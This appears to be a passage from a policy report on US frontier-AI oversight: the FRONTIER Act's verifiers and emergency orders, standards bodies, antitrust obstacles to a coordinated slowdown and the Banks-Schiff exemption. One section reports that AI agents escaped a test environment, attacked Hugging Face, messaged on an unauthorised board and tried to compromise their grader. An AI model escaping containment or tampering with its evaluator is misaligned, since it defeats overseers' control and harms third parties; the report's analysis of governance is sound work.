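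A standards body could also help coordinate a slowdown, because it would see every participating developer's next model before the public did. If several models showed the same dangerous ability, it could recommend a longer test for all of them, so that no developer fell behind the others by waiting. Lengthening a compulsory test from 30 days to 90 would delay each release by two months. It would slow research less, since developers could keep training models and using them internally during the test.

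The White House was considering a similar plan that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By 20 July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not reviewed it. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC's expertise is in securities, so it might struggle to supervise AI testing.

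The accord that Trump signed ten weeks later created no regulator. The Force could still recommend one in February.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The government already has a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under agreements with those companies. It can publish findings and voluntary standards, but Congress has never formally authorised it.

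In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have done so. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to vote the money separately. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI would also have overseen compulsory audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

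The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of oversight.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. It sorts them by revenue and by spending on AI development, both over the previous three years:

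| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

The Under Secretary can raise these thresholds but cannot lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand. But it also depends on dangerous models staying expensive, which DeepSeek's cheap training run gives some reason to doubt. A company that built a leading model after spending $900 million in three years would not need a safety framework or a verifier.

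The bill's registration requirement is much weaker than the national registry Hadfield proposed. A large developer must file details of its owners and pay a fee, or face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it operates unregistered. But the bill does not let the Under Secretary suspend a registration because a model is unsafe, so registration cannot be used to shut the model down.

### Verifiers and emergency orders

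The licensed verifiers are private organisations that must show they are independent of the AI industry. They judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is loose in one respect, because a model with enormous expected benefits could pass while carrying a considerable risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

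A verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommends fixes. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has another seven days to assess the response. A developer that withholds records or does not reply faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not clearly require developers to make the recommended fixes, although later regulations might.

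These checks also cover models that a developer uses only internally. An escape during testing, like OpenAI's in the summer, would probably count as a loss of control, which any frontier developer would have to report within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act is much less clear about such cases.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

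1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days, and can renew that order only after making a new finding.
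4. The developer can challenge a final order in court. Before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

Violating an order carries penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised measures like those of June, though officials could perhaps avoid the limit by citing a different reason.

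The proposals and existing arrangements differ widely in formal power:

| Who holds the power | Place on the ladder | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Convene | No set penalty |
| CAISI today | Publish findings | The developer goes untested |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Review and comment | The developer can release anyway |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Attach conditions to access, in effect license | The developer cannot deploy in the US |
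| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Demand information, review and comment | Fines for withholding records, but no clear penalty for rejecting advice |
| Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act | Block, for a limited time | Heavy fines and possible prison |

The verifiers fit this report's definition of a body with limited powers, and the Secretary is their backstop. The Under Secretary could, without anyone else's approval, issue binding rules on what safety frameworks must contain, and so does not fit the definition.

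The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before January.

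The main disagreement seems to be over state laws. The introduced version would bar states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting rules on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

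### A test that cannot stop a release

Suppose Congress made Hassabis's 30-day test compulsory but gave the evaluator no power to block a release. A developer that handed over a new model on 1 March could then release it on 31 March, whatever the evaluator had found.

On 25 March the evaluator reports a serious flaw. In 6 of 20 attempts, testers with ordinary computer skills got the model to break into a simulated hospital network. Calder's engineers think a repair would take six weeks, which would cost the company $300 million in lost sales.

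If the report is confidential, Calder compares that $300 million with what an attack might cost the company. It estimates a 10 percent chance of an attack that people trace to its model, and expects such an attack to cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, so Calder releases the model. Its calculation leaves out the harm to hospitals and their patients, who would suffer most of it.

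If the evaluator must publish a summary on the day it reports, hospitals and banks that had planned to buy the model postpone their contracts. Calder then expects to lose another $250 million if it releases the model unrepaired. Releasing now would cost $350 million and waiting would cost $300 million, so Calder repairs the model first. The evaluator still has no veto, but customers can act on its finding before the release.

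Even a confidential test might change Calder's mind if it revealed a danger to Calder itself, such as a way for outsiders to steal the model. But a developer that has knowingly accepted a flaw will learn nothing from a private report about it.

The evaluator may also have no result by the 31 March deadline if it is short of staff or Calder sends its records late. Calder can then release the model and truthfully say that it complied with the testing law. Congress could prevent some of these cases by starting the 30 days only when the evaluator has everything it asked for.

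The FRONTIER Act would give Calder more freedom because it has no waiting period. A developer must publish its own report on a model "before, or concurrently with" the release, and the verifier works to a separate schedule. Suppose the verifier gives Calder a favourable report in January, Calder releases the model on 1 March, and the verifier discovers the flaw on 10 March. The verifier has until 17 March to report it to Calder and the Under Secretary. Calder has until 24 March to say what it will do, and the verifier has until 31 March to judge the answer. Calder must send that judgment to the Under Secretary by 7 April. By then, customers would have been using the model for more than five weeks, and nobody could recall it if Calder had released it for anyone to download.

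The bill requires developers to publish the verifier's regular reports, with sensitive parts removed. It does not clearly require them to publish the urgent reports that verifiers send in between. Customers might therefore hear about the flaw months after officials, who would know by 17 March.

Calder's safety framework could still restrain it. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if Calder had promised not to release a model that failed this kind of test, releasing it would break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million a day. That would hurt a developer that only just qualifies as very large, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but would have little effect on a company with 20 times that revenue. The Attorney General could also seek a court order to comply, which would matter more than the fine.

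Calder could avoid this by loosening its promise before it releases the model. The bill lets a developer make a major change to its framework and publish the reasons up to 30 days later, so Calder could release the model before explaining the change. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might rule out the worst changes, but requiring developers to give notice before a change would be a simpler remedy.

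The last resort is an emergency order. An attack on a hospital network could seriously injure more than 50 people, but the Secretary would have to decide whether six successes against a simulated network made that danger imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. The example suggests that Fathom is right. If Calder declines a recommendation, the bill gives officials few options besides another assessment or an order that halts its product.

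### Who pays the evaluators

Nguyen and colleagues worry most about companies paying for their own supervision. They compare this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board has a majority of outside governors, but this does not fully reassure them, because the governors' interests can shift over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities.

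They would divide the work by funding source. Only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests. Companies would also sign multiyear agreements tying their payments to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

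The comparison with credit ratings fits the FRONTIER Act better than Hassabis's plan. Under the bill, each very large developer hires its own verifier and may prefer a lenient one, whereas under a compulsory levy every developer pays the same body and cannot switch after a harsh result. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but the bill also removes another reason to be careful by shielding them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

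Congress is the obvious source of money from outside the industry, but it cut the health planning agencies' funding within a decade of creating them. The $100 million a year in the June draft is only about 3 percent of what the smallest developer that counts as very large would spend on AI in a year. An evaluator does not need to match a developer's budget, but it must compete for some of the same staff and computing power.

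### Who decides

Public funding and public control can expose a safety body to politics. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce alone decides whether to issue an emergency order, even if the Under Secretary disagrees. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. A spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that drew most of the criticism. In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate their chief executive, who had resigned during a scandal. These events explain why a developer out of favour might fear an emergency order, and why the public might doubt that the Secretary would issue one against a company heFavoured. They do not show that the department would misuse the power.

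The bill deals much better with the first worry. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order, notify Congress of any order within three days and defend it at a hearing and in court. But when a verifier reports an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order. Requiring the Secretary to explain a refusal in writing, much as Bonneville must answer the Northwest council, would make inaction harder to hide.

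An industry body would not escape government influence either, since the courts require a public agency to supervise it closely. Secrecy would add to the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tests of frontier models will produce findings with military value, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. They want rules in place before the first secret finding on what the body publishes, what it tells only the developer and what it classifies. Without such rules, officials could gradually classify so much that customers learned nothing useful.

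### Too few testers

No institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and most of the people who could do it work for the developers. The accord gave six companies four weeks to hire outside auditors. They may well meet that deadline, since the accord doesn't specify auditors' qualifications.

The FRONTIER Act would set a higher standard, but a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay it indefinitely. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client. Even if everything went well, assessments might not become compulsory until about 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary could delay them further by licensing no verifiers, either because no applicant was good enough or because he or she disliked the scheme.

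Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for public service, stable careers for evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer. In the meantime, they would let companies lend engineers to build the shared tools. That seems a fair compromise, as long as those engineers do not also decide what counts as a pass.

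More staff would not fully solve the measurement problem. Models soon reach the top score on many tests, and a developer can change a model after it is tested. The three writers therefore prefer to certify how a company manages risk over time, and want any new body to say openly that its early results are provisional. Checking a company's process is more practical than declaring a model safe, but it can end up testing only whether the controls work as the company intended, which is the accord's weak standard. The FRONTIER Act calls for both an auditor to check whether a developer follows its framework and a verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

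### Protection for the leading companies

Rivals who agree on little else praised Hassabis's plan, which might suggest that it suits them. A compulsory 30-day test would probably hurt a new company more than it would hurt Google, because a newcomer may have only one product and little money to cover its expenses while it waits. A related complaint is that government approval would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model in July, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

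The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the first problem, since its most expensive duties fall on companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Its limits on state law benefit the leading companies more clearly. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that software and technology trade groups backed the June draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised its limits on state power. Those limits would have expired after three years. The narrower limits in the July bill have no end date, so they could remain in force even if a later administration weakly enforced the federal protections meant to justify them.

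The leading companies could gain more from writing the tests than they lose by taking them. A developer whose engineers design a test knows how to pass it, and can steer it away from risks its own models handle badly. Outside funding for the standards would reduce this advantage. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments, because regulators in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to accept a certificate that American companies designed for themselves.

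## Antitrust law and meetings between competing developers

Developers that meet to write safety tests could also use the meetings to agree to limit competition. American antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements, and it makes no general exception for good causes. In the worst cases, a company can be fined $100 million or more and its managers can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers and rivals who sue successfully can collect three times their losses.

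### How a slowdown could break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court interprets the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed agreements to slow AI development, describes two ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

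Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, are illegal automatically, or "per se". Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the competitors lose, whatever their reasons were. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If two carmakers each promise to build 10 percent fewer cars, the promise is illegal per se. If they build an engine factory together and agree how many engines it will make, a court will probably apply the rule of reason, because the limit is part of a joint project that may give customers something new.

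Suppose four competing AI developers agree that none of them will train a larger model for six months. They would be limiting what they produce without having a joint project, so a court could well treat the agreement like the carmakers' promise. The developers could answer that customers can still buy as much of the existing models as they want. The outcome is uncertain because no court has ruled on such an agreement, and few lawyers would advise a client to risk being the first to defend one.

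The balancing test might not protect the developers either. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public and an association could not argue the opposite. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably stops officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Developers would have to argue that safety helps competition, for example because customers buy more AI when they can trust it. That argument is plausible for a shared test but harder to make for a pause.

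The government has also treated a slower pace of innovation as a harm in itself. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. AI developers would say that their delay protected the public, unlike the alleged delay of pollution controls, but the engineers' case suggests that a good motive would not help them much.

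Having a government official at the meeting does not protect competing developers from antitrust liability. During the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this did not protect the companies, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity. Developers could be in the same position if the White House informally encouraged them to slow down together.

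### What a coordination body could discuss

The subjects that a body might put on its agenda carry very different risks:

| Agenda item | Antitrust risk | What a body could host today |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, attacks and incidents | Low | Exchange of technical details |
| Joint safety research | Low to moderate | A shared project with its own budget |
| Common safety tests | Moderate | Open drafting, with each developer free to use the tests or not |
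| Release dates | High | Separate, confidential reports to the body's staff |
| Limits on training compute | Very high | Drafting a rule for the government to impose |

Threat information is the safest subject for competing developers to discuss because the government has already approved something similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks, such as signs that help victims recognise one. Mondaq considers this a useful model for AI, at least for sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defences. The 2014 statement does not clearly cover discussions of what a company's next model can do or when customers will get it.

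The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the balancing test to research ventures, and companies that notify the government of their venture would owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses, not three times as much. Developers could therefore pool money to study how to keep a model under control. But the act generally does not protect a promise to stay out of other research, such as a clause forbidding each developer to work on more capable models in the meantime.

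Common tests carry antitrust risk because a standard can exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, which protects electrical wires in buildings, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The motion to allow it failed by 394 to 390. The steel makers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and some of them may have believed it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a maker of plastic conduit could sue. An AI body could reduce this risk by including small companies and outside experts and by publishing its reasons. Large electricity customers, for example, have a say in power companies' votes on electricity standards.

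Release dates and training compute are among the main ways developers compete. A body's staff could still ask each developer separately when it expects to release its next model, so that evaluators are ready in time. They could not pass the answers on to rivals, because a court may find an illegal agreement among companies that coordinate through a go-between. If a test result were worrying, the staff could publish it and let each developer decide alone what to do. Hassabis's standards body might recommend that every developer wait longer, which would be legally riskier if the developers had first promised each other to follow the recommendation.

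A more promising route to limits on compute is for developers to draft a limit and propose it to a regulator, as fishers on a council propose catch limits. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law or regulation, even one that would hurt their rivals. If the regulator adopted the limit, the restriction would come from the law and not from a private agreement. However, the developers could not promise each other to obey the draft while they waited. No American agency has clear authority to impose such a limit on training, so at present the proposal would have to go to Congress.

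### The incidents and the call for a slower pace

The legal question became urgent after the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI systems exploit software weaknesses. By Holland & Knight's account, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, escaped the isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

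Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI came forward on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

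Hugging Face might have learned sooner where the attack came from if there had been a channel for sharing threat information. Each company could also have improved its test environment without asking a competitor. The incidents therefore support the safest agenda items more directly than they support a joint slowdown.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew a broader conclusion in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work could keep up. He was also worried that developers were using AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between generations of models. Holland & Knight sets out the three steps that he proposed:

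1. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. A model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate, for instance, would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued. The limits could also cover training compute, the way developers run training, and the use of AI to improve AI.
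3. The agreement would eventually extend to governments that are not democratic, with inspections to verify that everyone complied.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, but antitrust law becomes an obstacle at the second. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. In a footnote he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The choice between mediation and waivers matters because, as the oil companies' defeat in 1940 shows, mediation would protect the developers only if it had a basis in a statute or ended in a government rule.

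Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call for pacing the same day. Altman's support does not show whether OpenAI thinks it needs an antitrust waiver. A company may legally slow down alone, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals, which a joint agreement is meant to prevent.

It is also unclear how much protection the companies want. PYMNTS describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a safety waiver would still be broad if it covered how much computing power a company may use.

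### The Banks-Schiff exemption

Two senators had started work on an exemption before Amodei's essay. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would create an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection for defined kinds of cooperation between competitors. It would cover cooperation on risks such as theft of models by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control or dangerously improves itself.

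The bill would let companies share information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed limit. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that the leading developers had agreed to slow down.

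The protection is weaker than it appears, and it is least certain for a pause, when the companies would need it most. If sued, they would have to prove that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct serving other ends. A pause would also save each developer a great deal of money and give it longer to profit from its current models, and a plaintiff would certainly point to those benefits.

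The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An official who believed that an American pause would help China take the lead could use this power against developers who sincerely wanted to be careful.

The bill states that the protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing a market, but it does not say the same about agreements to delay. The exclusive purpose test would probably exclude an ordinary price-fixing deal anyway, but a refusal to deal with a developer that would not join the pause is a harder case. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the same list to both kinds of cooperation.

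The text became more favorable to the companies as it developed. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed a House version under which companies would notify both the FTC and the Justice Department. The senators' amendment of 13 July, which GovInfo reproduces, dropped the notice to the FTC. It protected only exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a delay, and the Attorney General could remove the protection by finding bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct. Ten days later, the separate Banks-Schiff bill expressly protected the agreements themselves and left a court to decide whether the companies had proved their purpose.

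The senators had tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a place for it earlier in the year. But the Senate voted on 14 July not to begin debating its version of the bill (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and a companion bill went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026).

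In early December, congressional leaders were close to releasing a final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until they published it, nobody outside the negotiations could be sure whether it contained the exemption. If it did not, the separate bills would expire with the current Congress in January.

### Is an exemption necessary, and whom would it help?

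Most antitrust officials who have spoken publicly think developers can cooperate on safety under existing law. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argues that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, says existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

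The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September. It can also issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), by a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The Chamber of Commerce's panel mostly agreed. Nearly every expert opposed an exemption, and several favoured guidance.

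Supporters of the Banks-Schiff bill reply that uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, as saying that companies with legal protection "lose the excuse for staying silent". This argument has some merit, because guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A developer that follows the Justice Department's advice can still face an expensive lawsuit from a customer.

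However, the supporters are mostly defending a different part of the bill. The senators' press release emphasises Chinese espionage and the sharing of threat information, and does not list agreements to delay among the key provisions. Gail Slater, another former head of the Antitrust Division, praises the exemption for helping developers coordinate their defences against foreign adversaries. Her endorsement is credible on that subject, but it is not evidence that she supports a joint slowdown.

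Kanter and Amodei are also partly talking about different things. Kanter is probably right that most exchanges about threats and safety techniques are already legal. But an agreement to limit training compute is risky under current law, and a business review letter cannot protect it from private lawsuits. If a joint slowdown is worth having, the developers need a statute or a government order. The laws on defective products that Khan points to do not remove that need, because they mostly take effect after a company has sold something harmful, and the summer's incidents involved models in testing.

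Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leaders from new competitors. Some smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but accept that safety talks could take place under a suitable structure.

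A slowdown among the leaders would not by itself keep new companies out. Smaller rivals could keep working and catch up, which is one reason the leaders might refuse to slow down. Ferguson's objection is stronger when the leaders also help write regulations that are expensive for newcomers to follow. A body could partly answer it by publishing any agreement, setting an early end date and exempting companies far behind the frontier from its limits. Secret notices, which the Banks-Schiff bill allows, would increase the suspicion.

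An American antitrust exemption would not apply abroad, so developers that sell in Europe would also need to satisfy competition officials there. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

American law already offers a narrower way to protect agreements between competitors. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for purposes of national defence, which it defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under section 708 of the act, companies can make voluntary agreements at the government's invitation:

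1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The president can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting the companies.
2. The official chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair, or their delegates, must also be there. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The public can attend unless the subject falls under a legal exception, such as one for trade secrets.
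3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the government could not reasonably manage without one.

The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. A company that follows it has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. The company must prove that it kept to the rules and that its conduct fell within the agreement. It loses the defence if the opposing party shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also offers some protection from suits for breach of contract during an emergency, which could matter to a developer that had promised customers a new model.

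The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump let the homeland security and health secretaries invite companies to cooperate on medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting that May, and the resulting agreement took effect on 17 August. It allowed manufacturers and distributors to work with FEMA on who would make scarce goods and where the goods should go. FEMA could collect commercially sensitive figures and combine them before rivals saw them. A detailed plan for masks and other protective equipment followed in December.

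In April, the Justice Department told McKesson, Cardinal Health and three other distributors within days that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government on supplies. The letter helped those companies when they needed it, but it did not protect them from private lawsuits. The formal agreement gave better protection, but it arrived months later, after the worst shortages of the spring had passed.

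AI developers would probably need both tools. A developer can release several models in five months, but the government could prepare an agreement before an emergency. A coordination body could draft it, keep plans ready for events such as a stolen model or an escaped agent, and run exercises. A Senate-confirmed official would still have to chair the meetings to develop the agreement. In 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek section 708 agreements with nuclear companies about fuel supplies, so the government does not have to wait for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

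Sharing information about attacks on models and planning a joint response would fit section 708 well, but a slowdown would fit less well. The pandemic and nuclear fuel agreements were meant to increase or secure supplies, and the section's title mentions expanding production. Its main text more broadly covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense", so a temporary limit on training might qualify if the threat were specific enough. A customer or an excluded competitor could still challenge that reading in court.

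The Attorney General's finding may be the hardest requirement to meet. The Attorney General would have to explain why separate pauses by each company, outside evaluators or an ordinary regulation would not be enough. That is reasonable to demand before rivals agree to hold back a technology, and the Banks-Schiff bill has no similar requirement. But it also means developers could not use section 708 without the cooperation of an administration whose officials have so far doubted that developers need special treatment. Even with that cooperation, the agreement would bind only the developers that chose to join.

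## How a small number of mobile developers changes the picture

If an agreement binds only the developers that join it, its success depends on how many developers there are and what each would lose by staying out. Only about five American companies train models at or near the frontier. A group that small is easier to organise, but each refusal does more damage. These companies can also move some of their work to another state or country, which could make it harder to hold them to an agreement.

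### Small groups and holdouts

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members. A member will pay the full cost if its own share of the benefit exceeds that cost, and shares are larger in smaller groups.

Suppose a centre that analyses AI accidents costs $40 million a year and saves the industry $300 million. If five developers share the savings equally, each saves $60 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the centre alone. With 20 developers, each saves only $15 million, so several would have to split the cost.

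Olson expected even small groups to spend too little. A developer that pays for the centre will stop expanding it when another $1 million of spending would save the developer less than $1 million, even if it would save the whole industry $4 million. If the members differ in size, the largest tends to pay while the others benefit for free.

A member that funds most of the centre also gains power over it, because staff may hesitate to blame an accident on the company that covers most of their salaries. A few large members can dominate a body even without funding it, since three developers that agree can outvote the other two members of a five-member body. A compulsory levy would stop members from threatening to withhold money, but it wouldn't reduce their voting power.

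The damage from a missing member depends on what the group is trying to do. A developer that ignores the accident centre takes nothing from the others, but one that ignores a joint slowdown can take their customers. Olson described the same problem among companies that hold back production to raise prices. One company that keeps producing can capture much of the gain, so nearly all of them have to take part, and each can demand a lot in return for joining. With five equal developers, a single holdout starts with a fifth of the market.

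Full agreement is more likely when there are fewer developers. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept is 59 percent with five developers (0.9^5) but only 12 percent with 20.

Real developers do not decide independently, because they face the same government and the same news. Suppose political pressure is strong half the time and weak the other half, and each developer has a 99 percent chance of accepting when it is strong and an 81 percent chance when it is weak. Each developer's average chance of accepting is still 90 percent, but the chance that all five accept is now 65 percent, and the chance that all 20 accept is 42 percent.

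Developers also react to each other, which can make agreement less likely. If four of five have promised to slow down, the fifth can gain more by refusing. If that reduces its probability of accepting to 50 percent, the chance of a full agreement falls to 33 percent. A body could reduce this temptation by having the promises take effect only once all five have signed. The fifth developer could then still block the agreement, but it could not profit from the others' restraint.

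Grace (*An easy coordination problem?*, 2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people usually assume. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are rich, powerful and clever. She thinks that if the four decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to verify it.

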